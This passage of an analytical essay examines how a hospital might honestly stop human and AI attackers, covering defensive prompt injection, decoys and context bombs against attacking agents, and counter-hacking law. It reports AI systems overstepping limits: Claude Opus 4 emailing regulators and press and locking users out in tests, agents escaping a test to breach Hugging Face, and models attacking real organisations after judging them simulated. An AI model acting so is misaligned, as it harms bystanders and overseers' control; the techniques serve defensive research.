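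That is a large improvement to get from honest words alone, but he still has nearly a one in five chance. The hospital can do better by combining persuasion with a change in the rules. If a password reset needs approval from two people in different departments, one tired technician can no longer let him in by mistake. She can also refuse honestly and without arguing by saying that she can't do it alone.

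The guard should also send its warning about the fake supplier to everybody the extortionist might ask, not just the technician.

### When an opponent's supporters stop cooperating

Gene Sharp's theory of nonviolent action is based on the same idea, on the scale of a country. Sharp, an American political scientist, thought that rulers have power only because other people obey them. In *The Politics of Gene Sharp*, Martin (2013) counts this consent theory among Sharp's three main contributions, and notes that activists took up his ideas enthusiastically while few academics paid them much attention.

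Sharp's *Politics of Nonviolent Action* describes three ways nonviolent action can succeed: conversion, accommodation and nonviolent coercion. He later added a fourth, disintegration, which he calls the most important addition to a 1997 edition of the text on which *How Nonviolent Struggle Works* is based. The table applies all four to an extortion gang.

| Mechanism | What happens to the opponent | In an extortion gang |
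|---|---|---|
| Conversion | He comes to agree with the other side | The leader decides that attacking hospitals is wrong |
| Accommodation | He still disagrees, but thinks giving way is the better choice | He drops this hospital because the quarrel over it is splitting his gang |
| Nonviolent coercion | He wants to continue but can't | His programmers stop work, so he can't run the attack |
| Disintegration | His organisation falls apart | The members leave, and there is no gang left to make demands |

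Only conversion requires persuading the leader that he is wrong. "Nonviolent coercion" is a confusing name for something that needn't involve a threat. If the programmers simply quit, they haven't coerced anyone in the sense used so far, since the leader has no right to their help. If they say they will quit unless he pays them more, they are bargaining, and whether that is a threat depends on the baseline.

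Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or free a territory. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about 26 per cent of the violent ones.

These movements weren't randomly assigned to be violent or nonviolent, so other differences between them may affect the comparison. People may take up arms because a government is too brutal for protest to have a chance, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Researchers may also miss movements that the police crush before they grow large enough to count as campaigns. Many "nonviolent" campaigns included some rioters. *Nonviolent resistance and its discontents* also criticises the field for taking key assumptions for granted, when real movements are often divided over their demands and supporters. Still, the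 comparison shows that unarmed movements have often beaten governments willing to use force.

In Chenoweth and Stephan's analysis, nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when people the government relied on, such as soldiers and police, stopped supporting it. This matters more than converting the leaders, who seldom change their minds. In terms of the earlier decision model, this may be because a dictator who gives way could lose his wealth, his freedom or his life, while a policeman who refuses to fire on a crowd may lose only his job. The policeman may also have relatives in the crowd. The junior partner in the extortionist's gang is in the same position as the policeman.

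The direction of cause is less certain. Soldiers also desert governments they expect to fall, so some defections may result from a campaign's success. Refusing orders can also be deadly for the first soldier to do it, even if it is safe once many others have refused.

Nonviolent campaigns have done worse since that research. According to Waging Nonviolence (2017), they succeeded more than half the time on average between 1940 and 2010, but their success rate fell markedly from 2010 to 2016. Chenoweth doesn't attribute this decline to greater brutality. Between 1955 and 2013, 23 per cent of nonviolent campaigns faced mass killings, compared with 68 per cent of violent ones, and the figure for nonviolent campaigns had been falling.

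*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) attributes the decline in nonviolent movements' success partly to governments learning how to respond and partly to changes in the movements themselves. *Can nonviolent resistance survive COVID-19?* (Chenoweth, 2022) reports that by 2022 success rates were the lowest in more than a century. By then, governments had developed a standard set of methods against such movements, including restrictions on assembly and expression. A defender who relies on an attacker's supporters runs a similar risk, because a determined attacker can learn to keep them loyal or stop them from hearing the appeal.

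### What a defender may ask of bystanders

An attacker may have lost his right not to be deceived, but a bystander has done nothing to lose hers. So even if that justifies the guard in lying to the extortionist, it doesn't justify lying to the technician. Setting off a false fire alarm to clear the corridor would deceive dozens of innocent people, and some patients could get hurt in the rush. The guard could instead say that a man is behaving violently outside room 12 and ask everyone to leave by the east stairs.

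Someone who agrees to take a risk needs to know what it is. If the guard asks a visitor to step between the porter and the manager, it shouldn't quote the 3.6 per cent from the street cameras as if it applied here, because none of those 12 peacemakers was attacked with a weapon. If the porter has a knife, the guard needs to tell the visitor that first, and should probably tell him to stay away. The technician should also know that the extortionist may threaten her once she refuses.

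Full disclosure of the danger will deter some people from helping. A defender who thinks one visitor's help could save the manager's life has a strong motive not to mention the knife. But the visitor could then die from a danger he never agreed to face, and he has as much claim to protection as the manager.

The guard could also break its own rule through other people. If it sends the extortionist's name to 400 employees and asks them all to ring him until he gives up, it has organised others to threaten him, which is coercion by proxy. A useful test is whether the rule would allow the guard to do what it is asking of others.

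If the guard applied that test without exception, it couldn't call the police, because they might arrest the man by force. But unlike an angry crowd, the police have public authority, legal limits and their own duty to check what the guard says. The guard also can't call off a crowd. It can tell officers what it knows and let them decide whether to use force. It can also ask employees not to help the man, since they would only be withholding something he has no right to.

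### AI models that contacted outsiders

An AI that witnesses wrongdoing is a kind of bystander, and some models have reported it without being asked. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests before release, describes a simulation in which the model managed information for a drug company. The model found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious side effects from regulators. It emailed the Food and Drug Administration and another federal watchdog, copied in a news organisation, and offered to provide documents. The simulated user had asked only a loosely related question and had no chance to intervene.

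The model's instructions were to act boldly in service of its values and follow its conscience, even against normal procedures. Anthropic saw similar but less extreme behaviour with subtler prompts. In other tests, the model locked users out of systems. A classifier searched 414 test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested, and found 58 by Claude Opus 4, compared with 36 to 45 by three other Claude models. Not all of those actions were reports to outsiders, and the testers had designed many of the conversations to provoke trouble, so the numbers don't show how often the models would make such reports in ordinary use.

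Other models did the same as Claude Opus 4. In SnitchBench, a test the programmer Theo Browne published soon afterward, models from several developers contacted the authorities about apparent corporate crimes.

Anthropic thought that such reports might be right in principle but could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information. An AI at work often sees a few documents and can't visit the office or speak to the people named in them. Someone who wanted to hurt the drug company could therefore plant a convincing forged memo and let the AI send the accusation, which might seem more credible because it came from the company's own system.

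Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so one kind of innocent document could trigger false reports from many companies. Those reports would be harder to correct than one person's mistaken email, which the sender can ring to apologise for the next day. An accusation that reaches the press is even harder to take back, and publicity can also pressure a wrongdoer in ways the guard isn't allowed to.

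Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should basically rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. It can still object, decline to continue and raise its concerns with the people it works for. This restriction prevents many false alarms, but it may leave real victims unwarned if those people are the wrongdoers.

The hospital can reduce that harm by deciding beforehand whom the guard may contact. A suspicious login might go to the technician, who can check it with one call, so a false alarm would take only a few minutes of her time. Evidence of a break-in could go to the head of security and to a second person outside that department, so that the guard has someone else to tell if it discovers that the head of security is the extortionist's accomplice. The hospital could also authorise the guard to call the police directly when someone is in immediate danger.

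## Can text stop an AI agent that is attacking a computer system?

While the guard calls the police and warns the staff, the extortionist's AI agent is still searching the hospital's network. Tracebit's *Context bombs*, a newsletter from a company that sells decoys for catching intruders, reports that agents in its tests took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, which left defenders about 8 minutes to respond. But the agent has to read the hospital's files and error messages to navigate the network, and the hospital controls the text in many of them.

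### How words reach the agent

Suppose the extortionist has told his agent to get administrator rights. The agent then repeats three steps:

1. **Plan:** the model goes through everything it has read so far and chooses what to do next, such as listing the files on a server.
2. **Act:** the harness, which is the software around the model, runs the command.
3. **Read:** the harness adds the server's reply to the text the model works from, and the model plans again.

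The defender's text enters at the third step. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, describe the server's replies as a communication channel between the defender and the agent. *AgentTrap* (2026) points out that the agent has to work out its target's state mainly from these replies, so it may fail to recognise a trap.

An attacking AI agent receives its operator's orders and the server's replies as one long text. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but the training doesn't always work. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions into material that a model is supposed to treat as information, and the model follows them. Criminals do this to ordinary AI assistants, for example by hiding orders in a web page. Defenders can do it to an attacking agent by putting instructions in the server's replies.

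Instructions are only one of the things a defender might plant.

| Planted text | Why the agent might stop | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction | It follows the text as if its operator had written it | A file tells the agent to search somewhere else |
| False evidence | It changes its plan because of what the text says | A fake report says that the real patient database is a trap |
| A forbidden subject | The model's safety training, or a filter run by its provider, ends the run | A fake password contains text the model won't process |
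| A true warning | It finds out that the task is unauthorised and refuses | A notice says that the server holds patients' records and that nobody has permission to copy them |

Defenders often put the text in a decoy, such as a fake password that no legitimate user needs. Few besides intruders will read it, and the system can send an alert when someone does. Security companies call a decoy with an alarm a canary.

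### Mantis and CHeaT

Mantis, which Pasquini and colleagues released in October 2024, was one of the first systems to use prompt injection against attackers. It runs decoys, such as a file server that lets anyone log in, beside the real services. When an agent breaks into a decoy, Mantis adds instructions to the decoy's next reply and formats them so that a person looking at the screen wouldn't see them.

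Mantis waits for the break-in partly to make sure that the visitor is hostile. The researchers also found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress. Instructions that seemed to help the agent finish its attack worked better than instructions to ignore its orders.

In its stalling mode, Mantis sends the agent to search a fake file system in which every folder contains more folders. Mantis could list thousands of folders at a time, which would make most people suspicious, but none of the agents turned back, and each list added to their operator's bill. In its counter-attacking mode, Mantis gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's computer. The researchers acknowledge that this raises legal and ethical problems.

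Researchers tested Mantis on three practice machines with simple security flaws, against three attacking agent programs that ran mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without Mantis, the best program succeeded in at least 90 per cent of runs. With Mantis, the agents succeeded in less than 3 per cent of runs, and Mantis stalled or counter-attacked them in about 95 per cent.

Pasquini and colleagues chose easy machines because an agent that can quickly find a real flaw is less likely to get caught in a decoy first. Most of Mantis's failures happened because the agent bungled its attack on the decoy and moved on to the real service. The stalling result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers ended each run after 30 rounds.

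*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents CHeaT, a tool that defends systems by planting misleading text in places such as log files and web-page comments. Most of its 15 techniques rely on agents' habits, such as trusting whatever they read and following one lead until it runs out, rather than on injected instructions. CHeaT protected all 11 practice machines in the paper's tests.

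Ayzenshteyn and colleagues assumed that nobody would help an agent that got stuck. The extortionist could check on his agent every hour and restart it, though they argue that he would then lose the speed he wanted an agent for.

These results come from old models. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) says that developers increasingly train models to resist injected text, so the 95 per cent figure may not hold for current models.

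### Do plain warnings work?

The guard may not lie, so the last row of the table matters most to it. Lee and Park (2026), in *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agents*, tested something close to it. They gave web-browsing agents three harmful tasks: collecting people's contact details from a university site, writing divisive comments about news articles, and looking for security flaws in an online shop. Each request used a trick that had already got past some models' safety training. The researchers then hid one of three kinds of text in the websites:

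- **Faked system message:** text that poses as a message from whoever runs the model and tells it to refuse.
- **Plain warning:** a notice that the task is unauthorised, harmful or illegal.
- **Optimised text:** the product of their system, AutoGuard, in which one model writes candidate texts, tries them on agents and revises the failures. A further 500 rounds of testing then pick the most reliable of 100 candidates.

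| Text on the website | Agent refused | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 78% |
| Faked system message | 20.9% | 73.2% |
| Plain warning | 22.3% | 71.1% |
| Optimised text | 80.9% | 9.1% |

Plain warnings did little on average, with one exception. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was collecting contact details, a plain warning raised its refusals from 21 to 86 per cent and cut successful attacks from 67 to 8 per cent. The optimised text did hardly any better, with 87 per cent refusals.

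That warning was also the closest of the three to honest persuasion. It said that the site held personal data, that automated collection might break privacy law, and that the agent should consider whether it had consent. The other two were more aggressive. The news site's warning claimed that writing such a comment, even as a joke, broke OpenAI's policy, and the shop's warning threatened prosecution. These two barely affected GPT-5.1, whose refusals rose from 20 to 26 per cent on the news task and from 3 to 6 per cent on the shop task.

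The tasks differed as well as the warnings, so we can't conclude that honesty works better. Other models also mostly ignored the privacy warning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, refused 14 per cent of the time without it and 15 per cent with it. The result does show that a mostly factual notice can stop some models on some tasks, and no one has shown as much for the extortionist.

The optimised text worked on nearly every model, but it isn't honest, so a truthful guard couldn't use it as it stands. It is written as a safety policy that overrides anything the user asks for, and a website's owner has no authority to issue one. It also lists the excuses attackers commonly use and tells the agent to reject them all.

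The text probably doesn't work by appealing to the model's values either. Lee and Park also tried it on a version of the open model Llama 3.3 whose ability to refuse had been largely removed. The attack success rate fell from 88 per cent to zero on the contact-details task, from 99 per cent to zero on the shop task, and from 86 to 23 per cent on the news task. They think the model was simply following an instruction. The result is encouraging for defenders worried about models without safety training, though the researchers tested only one such model, and not a recent one.

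### Text that sets off a model's safeguards

Other planted text doesn't try to give the agent a reason to stop. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (July 2026) reported tests of short texts about subjects that models or their providers treat as dangerous or forbidden. The subjects were unrelated to hacking, because an agent that gets far enough to find the text is obviously willing to hack. Tracebit notes that malware authors had already used such text to stop AI tools from inspecting their code.

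Tracebit built a cloud account with about 300 resources, such as databases and stored passwords, and deliberately included ten ways to attack it. Agents running on five leading models started with limited access. In some runs, the company added a decoy password containing the text.

| What the agent achieved, average of five models | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
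| Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| At least one of the ten attacks | 91% | 15% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models tested in the 152 runs, got administrator access in 93 per cent of its runs without the text and in none with it. Every agent that completed an attack in an account with the decoy also set off the decoy's alarm.

Tracebit sells these decoys and has since added the texts to its product, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the accounts without the text had no decoy. An ordinary fake password might have distracted some agents, although it's hard to believe it would have stopped Opus 4.8 every time.

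A more serious problem is that the text has to suit the model. Different texts stopped the leading Western models and the Chinese ones, and most texts that worked in a short test failed in the middle of an attack, when the agent had already read tens of thousands of words. A hospital doesn't know which model it is facing. It might find out with traps like those in *Say Shibboleth*, which make an intruder write something, such as a reason for changing a system, before giving it fake credentials. The researchers used the wording, and any model name the agent gave, to pick the right model out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time. But they analysed the text afterwards, which may be too late to stop an attack in progress.

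Tracebit didn't test models without safety training, and there is good reason to expect worse results with them. If the extortionist runs such a model on his own computer, the text may have no safeguard to trigger. The Llama result doesn't settle this, because that model was following an instruction to refuse.

### A false report and eight other traps

Tracebit's next study, *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026), tested seven models against nine traps, separately and all together, in 773 runs of up to two hours. Most of these traps misled the agents or wasted their time. For example, one gave them encrypted files to crack in stages, and another offered a very slow recovery service.

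The most effective single trap was a fake security report that said the real targets were decoys. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report and in 2 of 40 with it. Some agents accepted the report and stopped early, with real weaknesses in front of them.

The report gave the agents a reason to think that carrying on was pointless, and they acted on it. It contained no order to stop and no mention of a forbidden subject. In the earlier decision model, it lowered their estimate of p, the chance of success. The guard can't use this trap because the reason was false. But if the hospital had a true report of the same kind, perhaps one showing that last week's flaws had all been repaired, the guard could let the agent find it, though the agent might check for itself.

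Using all nine traps together worked even better against those four models, which reached no objectives in 40 runs. Of the other three, GPT-6 Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, Opus in 3 and GLM in 2. The traps clearly didn't stop Astra, though with only ten runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 97 per cent.

The added traps did slow Astra down. Its average run lasted 81 minutes instead of 9, cost $21.77 instead of $5.55, and completed 1.1 objectives instead of 2.4. Some of the extra time came after it had reached an objective, so a hospital wouldn't have gained all 72 minutes. The delay is better measured by how many agents succeeded within five minutes, which across all seven models was 41 of 71 without the traps and none of 70 with them. For a defender with an 8-minute window, that delay could matter more than the final score.

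These numbers aren't directly comparable with July's, because in October Tracebit left out runs in which the model refused or its provider blocked it, and those were the outcomes it was trying to cause in July. The company also says that more capable models are already harder to deceive, and it expects its research to end up in their training data.

### Decoys that give no orders

Two studies from November 2026 tested decoys without injected instructions, and both suggest that ordinary security did much of the work.

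In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a model read a web application's source code and plan decoys for it. When a visitor touched a decoy or tried an attack where the model had predicted one, a router sent all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The two attackers were an agent running on Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions.

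| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | With decoys and the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used to design the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

Set-up failures prevented two of ARTEX's first 40 runs with the defence, and seven more were invalid, so its first zero is out of 31 valid runs. The agent often kept attacking. ARTEX broke into the copy in 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The decoys identified the intruder, and the router protected the system.

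This makes the defence depend less on how the agent assesses the decoys. It works as long as the agent touches a decoy before it finds a real flaw, and agents usually touched one within six requests. However, Roh and colleagues didn't compare it with blocking the same visitors, which might have protected the application just as well.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) compared removing a leaked password with replacing it with a decoy. A small model attacked a system that leaked a real password on one of its pages, and stole the protected records in all 20 runs. It failed in all 20 runs when Ghifiardi removed the leak, and in all 20 when he put a fake password in its place and cut off anyone who used it. The decoy therefore prevented no more thefts than removing the leak did, but it identified and shut out the attacker in 19 runs.

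In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi had put decoys beside the leak instead of in its place. The agent ignored them, read the real password and took the records in six requests. His models were much smaller than those in the other studies, and he removed the only weakness the agent had been told about. A hospital has weaknesses that nobody has found yet, so decoys may prevent more there than in his experiment. Still, a defender who has time for only one should repair a known leak rather than plant text.

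### Agents that expect a trap

In most of these experiments nobody had told the agent about the defence, but a competent extortionist will learn about it from the same research. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) expected attackers to adapt quickly to any predictable pattern.

Attackers can adapt by giving the agent better instructions. In *Rouxii* (2026), agents using the same models recognised decoy systems 19 per cent of the time with an ordinary prompt and 97 per cent when the prompt explained how to spot them. *AgentSnare* (2026) also reports that advanced agents learn to bypass fixed decoys, and proposes decoys that change as the agent explores. Roh and colleagues say that AgentSnare let no agent exploit the real target in 15 tasks, with three attempts at each. AgentTrap, which also adapts its replies, lowered agents' success rate only from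 95.8 to 79.2 per cent.

Recognising traps doesn't always stop agents from falling for them. In five of its runs, ARTEX correctly called one item a decoy and then reported another planted secret as genuine. The security company Horizon3.ai found a similar pattern when it compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human professionals. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) concludes that deception still works on AI attackers, though for different reasons than on people. Roh and colleagues add that the models kept acting on traps they said they had recognised. Horizon3.ai sells automated security testing, and participants in its test decided what to attack but didn't carry out the attacks.

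Attackers can also screen what their agent reads. When Lee and Park added a second model to remove suspicious text from each page, attacks succeeded 79 per cent of the time on the contact-details task and 84 per cent on the news task, almost as often as with no defence. Screening made the agent about three times slower and 32 per cent more expensive per page. Lee and Park call this a substantial barrier, which it might be for someone scraping a million websites, but hardly for an extortionist who has chosen one hospital. Lee and Park partly restored the defence by disguising real information as suspicious text so that the second model deleted it, but this protected the contact details and not the news site.

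Telling an agent to expect traps can also help the defender. In earlier tests, Tracebit found that simply warning agents about possible deception sharply reduced full compromises, presumably because the agents became more cautious. The prompt in *Rouxii* was different because it taught agents how to recognize decoys.

An honest guard could try to get the same effect by posting a notice that some of the hospital's accounts are decoys, without identifying them. The agent's doubt would give the real accounts some protection, just as hidden trackers in some cars protected other people's cars. The notice would have to be true, and an agent may take a warning from its target less seriously than one from its operator.

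### When the hospital's own agents read it

If the hospital uses AI agents to look after its servers, a planted text that stops the extortionist's agent may also stop the hospital's agents, because they may read it too.

When Lee and Park added their optimised text to websites where agents do harmless tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 13.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. They then rewrote the text to affect legitimate agents less. GPT-4o's success rate recovered, but the new version was worse at stopping attackers. On the contact-details task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's refusals dropped from 94 to 63 per cent.

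Putting the text in a decoy helps spare legitimate agents, because an agent doing its job has little reason to open every password it can find. But legitimate agents don't always keep to their jobs. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent that had been given the right password found the fake one, used it instead and was shut out. Tracebit also suggests choosing texts that don't affect the models a company uses itself, but that won't help a hospital whose attacker uses the same model as the hospital.

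The consequences of mistaking a legitimate agent for an intruder depend on what the text or alarm does next. Ghifiardi blocked a suspected intruder for only 15 minutes, which a legitimate agent can recover from. But if that agent keeps the hospital's medication records up to date, even 15 minutes may be too long without a person to take over. If the hospital had used Mantis's counter-attacking mode, it could have gained control of an outsider's computer because an ordinary agent had opened the wrong file.

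### Stopping a run and stopping the attacker

Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratories, where the researchers chose the attacker, the target and when to stop counting. Roh and colleagues used a real attack program, but no real criminals were involved. Ghifiardi notes that others have put decoys with injected text on the open internet to detect AI agents. However, detecting an agent is much easier than showing that a text made it give up.

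The tests also measure success in single runs, while the extortionist can start as many as he likes. In Tracebit's October test with all nine traps, 19 per cent of runs overall reached an objective. At that rate, ten runs would give him about an 88 per cent chance of at least one success if the runs were independent. Tracebit calculated that, for the six models with complete records, the traps raised the cost of each objective 23-fold, from $1.33 to $31.10, which is still very little to someone demanding €100,000.

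The runs wouldn't be independent if the hospital responded well to the first alarm. It could cancel the stolen password, disconnect the server the agent had entered, and look for the flaw that let it in. A text that delays the agent for half an hour might give the technician time to do all of that, though the extortionist could still send another agent the next day.

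## Is stopping an AI attacker with text persuasion, deception or force?

A text that delays the extortionist's agent for half an hour could save the hospital. But the guard is not allowed to deceive or manipulate anyone, and most texts that work contain something false.

### Six kinds of planted text

| Planted text | What is false | What the extortionist loses | Harm beyond stopping the attack |
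|---|---|---|---|
| True notice that the access is unauthorised | Nothing | His agent's help, if it refuses to go on | None, if the notice is right |
| Forbidden but irrelevant content | Often only the fake password around it | The current run | May stop the hospital's own agents |
| Message posing as the agent's own instructions | Who wrote it | Control of his agent | Makes genuine instructions harder to trust |
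| False report that real targets are traps | The facts about the network | His chosen target | May mislead the hospital's staff |
| Endless task | That the task leads anywhere | Time and money | Someone else may get the bill |
| Text that makes the agent open its owner's machine | What the command is for | Control of his own computer | A break-in, perhaps at a stranger's |

Forbidden content is the hardest to classify. Examples on Schneier on Security include a request for steps to make inhalable anthrax and, for Chinese models, a reference to the man who faced the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. These make no false claim about the hospital, but they also give the agent no reason to leave it alone.

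The second kind of text often includes the third. Tracebit found that forbidden subjects often worked better when combined with ordinary prompt-injection tricks, and one of its published examples introduces the subject as a "System Override". That label is a lie, because the hospital has no authority to override anything in the extortionist's agent.

The harms in the last column can fall on innocent people. A new administrator who reads that the patient database is a decoy might leave it out of the backups. If the extortionist runs his agent on a stolen account, the account's owner gets the bill for the endless task.

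### Who is being influenced?

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute mentions an objection to the idea that AI systems deceive people: the systems may have no beliefs, goals or intentions. If they have no beliefs, nobody can deceive them either. On this view, the attacking agent is a tool, and planting text in its path is like fitting a lock that jams a burglar's drill.

The person running the attacking agent can still be deceived. Suppose the agent reads the defender's false report and tells the extortionist that every database in the hospital is a decoy. If he believes it and gives up, the defender has lied to him through his own agent. If the defender gives the agent an endless task, he may see that it is busy and pay for another hour. If forbidden content ends the agent's run, he may learn only that the run has ended, which is true.

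A defender could reply that it only wants to stop the extortionist's agent, and that any false belief the extortionist forms is a side effect. That is plausible if nobody is watching the agent run. But if the extortionist would restart the agent unless he believed the report, the defence depends on deceiving him.

The other view is that some models respond to reasons, whether or not they are conscious. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that broke into real organisations during what their instructions called a simulation. One of them, an unreleased research model, noticed that the computer it had compromised was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real, and it stopped. If that counts as responding to a reason, a true notice can be rational persuasion, and the accounts of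 manipulation apply directly to the agent.

The false report and the endless task would then deceive the agent. Using forbidden content, such as the anthrax request, would be manipulation on most accounts. Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", and the request is such a lever, though it hardly looks like a reason. The exception is when the model's provider runs a separate filter that cuts the connection, because the text then blocks the agent without changing how it reasons.

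Even if an agent can be manipulated, manipulating it may not wrong it. The same encyclopedia describes Sophie Gibert's argument that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. If she is correct and the agent has no rights, only the effects on people matter. Her critics want her to show that every wrongful case of manipulation violates a right.

Nobody knows which view is correct, and the answer may differ between models. A defender that must never deceive or manipulate may use forbidden content under the tool view, and even some false texts if they won't mislead any person. Under the reasons view, it may use only the true notice or a text that acts on a filter alone.

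In practice, this dispute matters less to the guard than the fact that it usually can't tell who will read a file. If it allowed itself to lie to software, it would end up lying to people too, because the technician, a security tester or the extortionist himself might open the file. Attackers sometimes take over from their agents by hand.

### Text that people can't see

One apparent solution is to hide the text from people. Pasquini and colleagues used web-page comments and codes that control what a terminal displays. Lee and Park used a setting that keeps part of a page off the screen. Tracebit suggests encoding the text as a string of letters and digits that a model can easily decode but a person probably wouldn't bother decoding. In early tests, the encoded text still worked about 90 per cent of the time.

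A false notice is still a lie when it is hidden, and the agent may repeat it to its owner. A true notice that is hidden could still count as manipulation, because one influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence.

Hiding a true notice from an AI agent's owner doesn't seem to make the notice manipulative on its own, whether the agent is the target or only a tool. If the agent is the target, the notice isn't hidden from it. A notice that stops a mere tool is like a bolt inside a door, which isn't manipulative just because a burglar can't see it, since it stops the tool without influencing the owner's mind.

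Hiding the message does make mistakes harder to correct. An authorised tester whose agent has stopped for no visible reason can't point out that the notice is wrong. Hidden messages also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the guard is honest. The hospital can avoid both problems by showing the same words on its login page, where people can read them.

### Breaking into the attacker's machine

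Pasquini and colleagues note that a defender who tricks an agent into giving access to its owner's computer could gather intelligence about the owner, take over the machine or use it to enter the rest of his network. The extortionist may have no moral grounds to complain, but doing this is probably illegal.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. It is also a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by knowingly sending a command. The Act covers practically any computer connected to the internet. It has an exception for lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but none for victims who retaliate. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have given some victims a defence, but neither became law.

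Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also forbids unauthorised access, even with a good motive. Consent must come from someone entitled to control access to the computer. If the hospital tricked the extortionist's software into giving it access, it could hardly claim that he had consented.

The other five kinds of text are legally safer because they stay on the hospital's own computers, and the intruder reads them only after breaking in. They could still be unlawful, especially if they damage something elsewhere.

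The practical objection to counter-attacks is that the targeted machine may not belong to the attacker. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its first public statement, on 16 July, the company said that the model behind the attack was "still not known", as the programmer Simon Willison recounts. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that the agents were its own until 20 July. They had escaped from a test and were looking for the answers to it.

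A counter-attack might have hit another of the agents' victims. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents had taken over an application run by a customer of the cloud service Modal and launched part of the attack from there. They also stored stolen passwords and attack code in a stranger's account on another service. If Hugging Face had tricked an agent into giving it access to the machine the agent was working on, Hugging Face might have broken into the Modal customer's container.

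A counter-attack might also have led to OpenAI sooner, but Hugging Face couldn't have known beforehand whether it would reach the culprit or a bystander. The companies eventually connected the attack to OpenAI by comparing evidence, including stolen passwords that both had found.

The hospital faces the same uncertainty. The extortionist's agent might be running on a computer at another hospital, and a command that damaged that computer could put patients there at risk.

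### Training agents to ignore warnings

Training agents to resist injected instructions protects the hospital's own assistants from criminals, but an agent that learns to ignore every message from a server will also ignore truthful warnings.

According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), the main defences so far assume that an injection arrives as an instruction. One method, called spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the developer's instructions. It cut the success rate of injections from over 50 per cent to below 2 per cent. Another, DataSentinel, gives a model an instruction and flags incoming text that overrides it. A plain statement of fact contains no instruction for DataSentinel to detect.

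This gives the guard a practical reason to write "These are real patients' records, and nobody has authorised this access" rather than "Stop immediately". However, a false report gets through for the same reason. Agents may also give such statements little weight. In one experiment the paper cites, comments claiming that code had passed an audit didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

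Training probably can't eliminate the influence of outside text on agents. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, quoted in Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026), argues that any untrusted text in a model's input influences its output. But that influence could become too small to stop an attack.

If defenders plant so many lies that half the notices on hospital servers are false, a developer who wants useful agents will train them to discount all notices, including true ones. The first hospital to plant a false report gets most of the benefit, but false reports make true notices less effective at every hospital that posts them. Fake system messages are probably less damaging, since developers already have good reason to train agents not to trust them.

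Anthropic's incidents show why honest operators would want their agents to take true notices seriously. Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded it was in a simulation and published the package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

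The agent had talked itself out of believing it was on the real internet. A credible notice could have corrected that, and Anthropic would have been glad if the agent had stopped. An honest operator, unlike the extortionist, can be worse off if its agent ignores such a notice.

Information doesn't always stop an AI attacker. In four runs, an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, broke into a real company that happened to share a name with its fictional target. Each time, it recognised that the company was real and carried on. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents, but they suggest that whether a notice works depends as much on the model's training as on the notice's wording.

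### Notices an agent can verify

An agent has little reason to believe a text file that anyone could have written. The hospital could attach a digital signature to its notice, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the key is tied to the hospital's web address, the agent can confirm that the hospital wrote the notice and that nobody has altered it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a similar measure for wartime, a "digital emblem" that would mark the computers of medical and humanitarian organisations as a red cross marks an ambulance. In one design, ADEM, the emblem carries a signature that software can check, and recognised authorities can vouch for the organisation using it. The design lets attackers check the emblem without revealing that they are about to attack, because otherwise they might not check. One worry is that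 the emblem would also help criminals find hospitals.

An emblem shows that a target is protected, but the extortionist may have told his agent that the hospital hired him to test its security. A signed notice could counter that lie by stating that authorised testers have a permit signed with the same key. The agent could then ask its operator for the permit, and a forged one would fail the signature check. Nobody seems to have tested whether such notices stop attacking agents.

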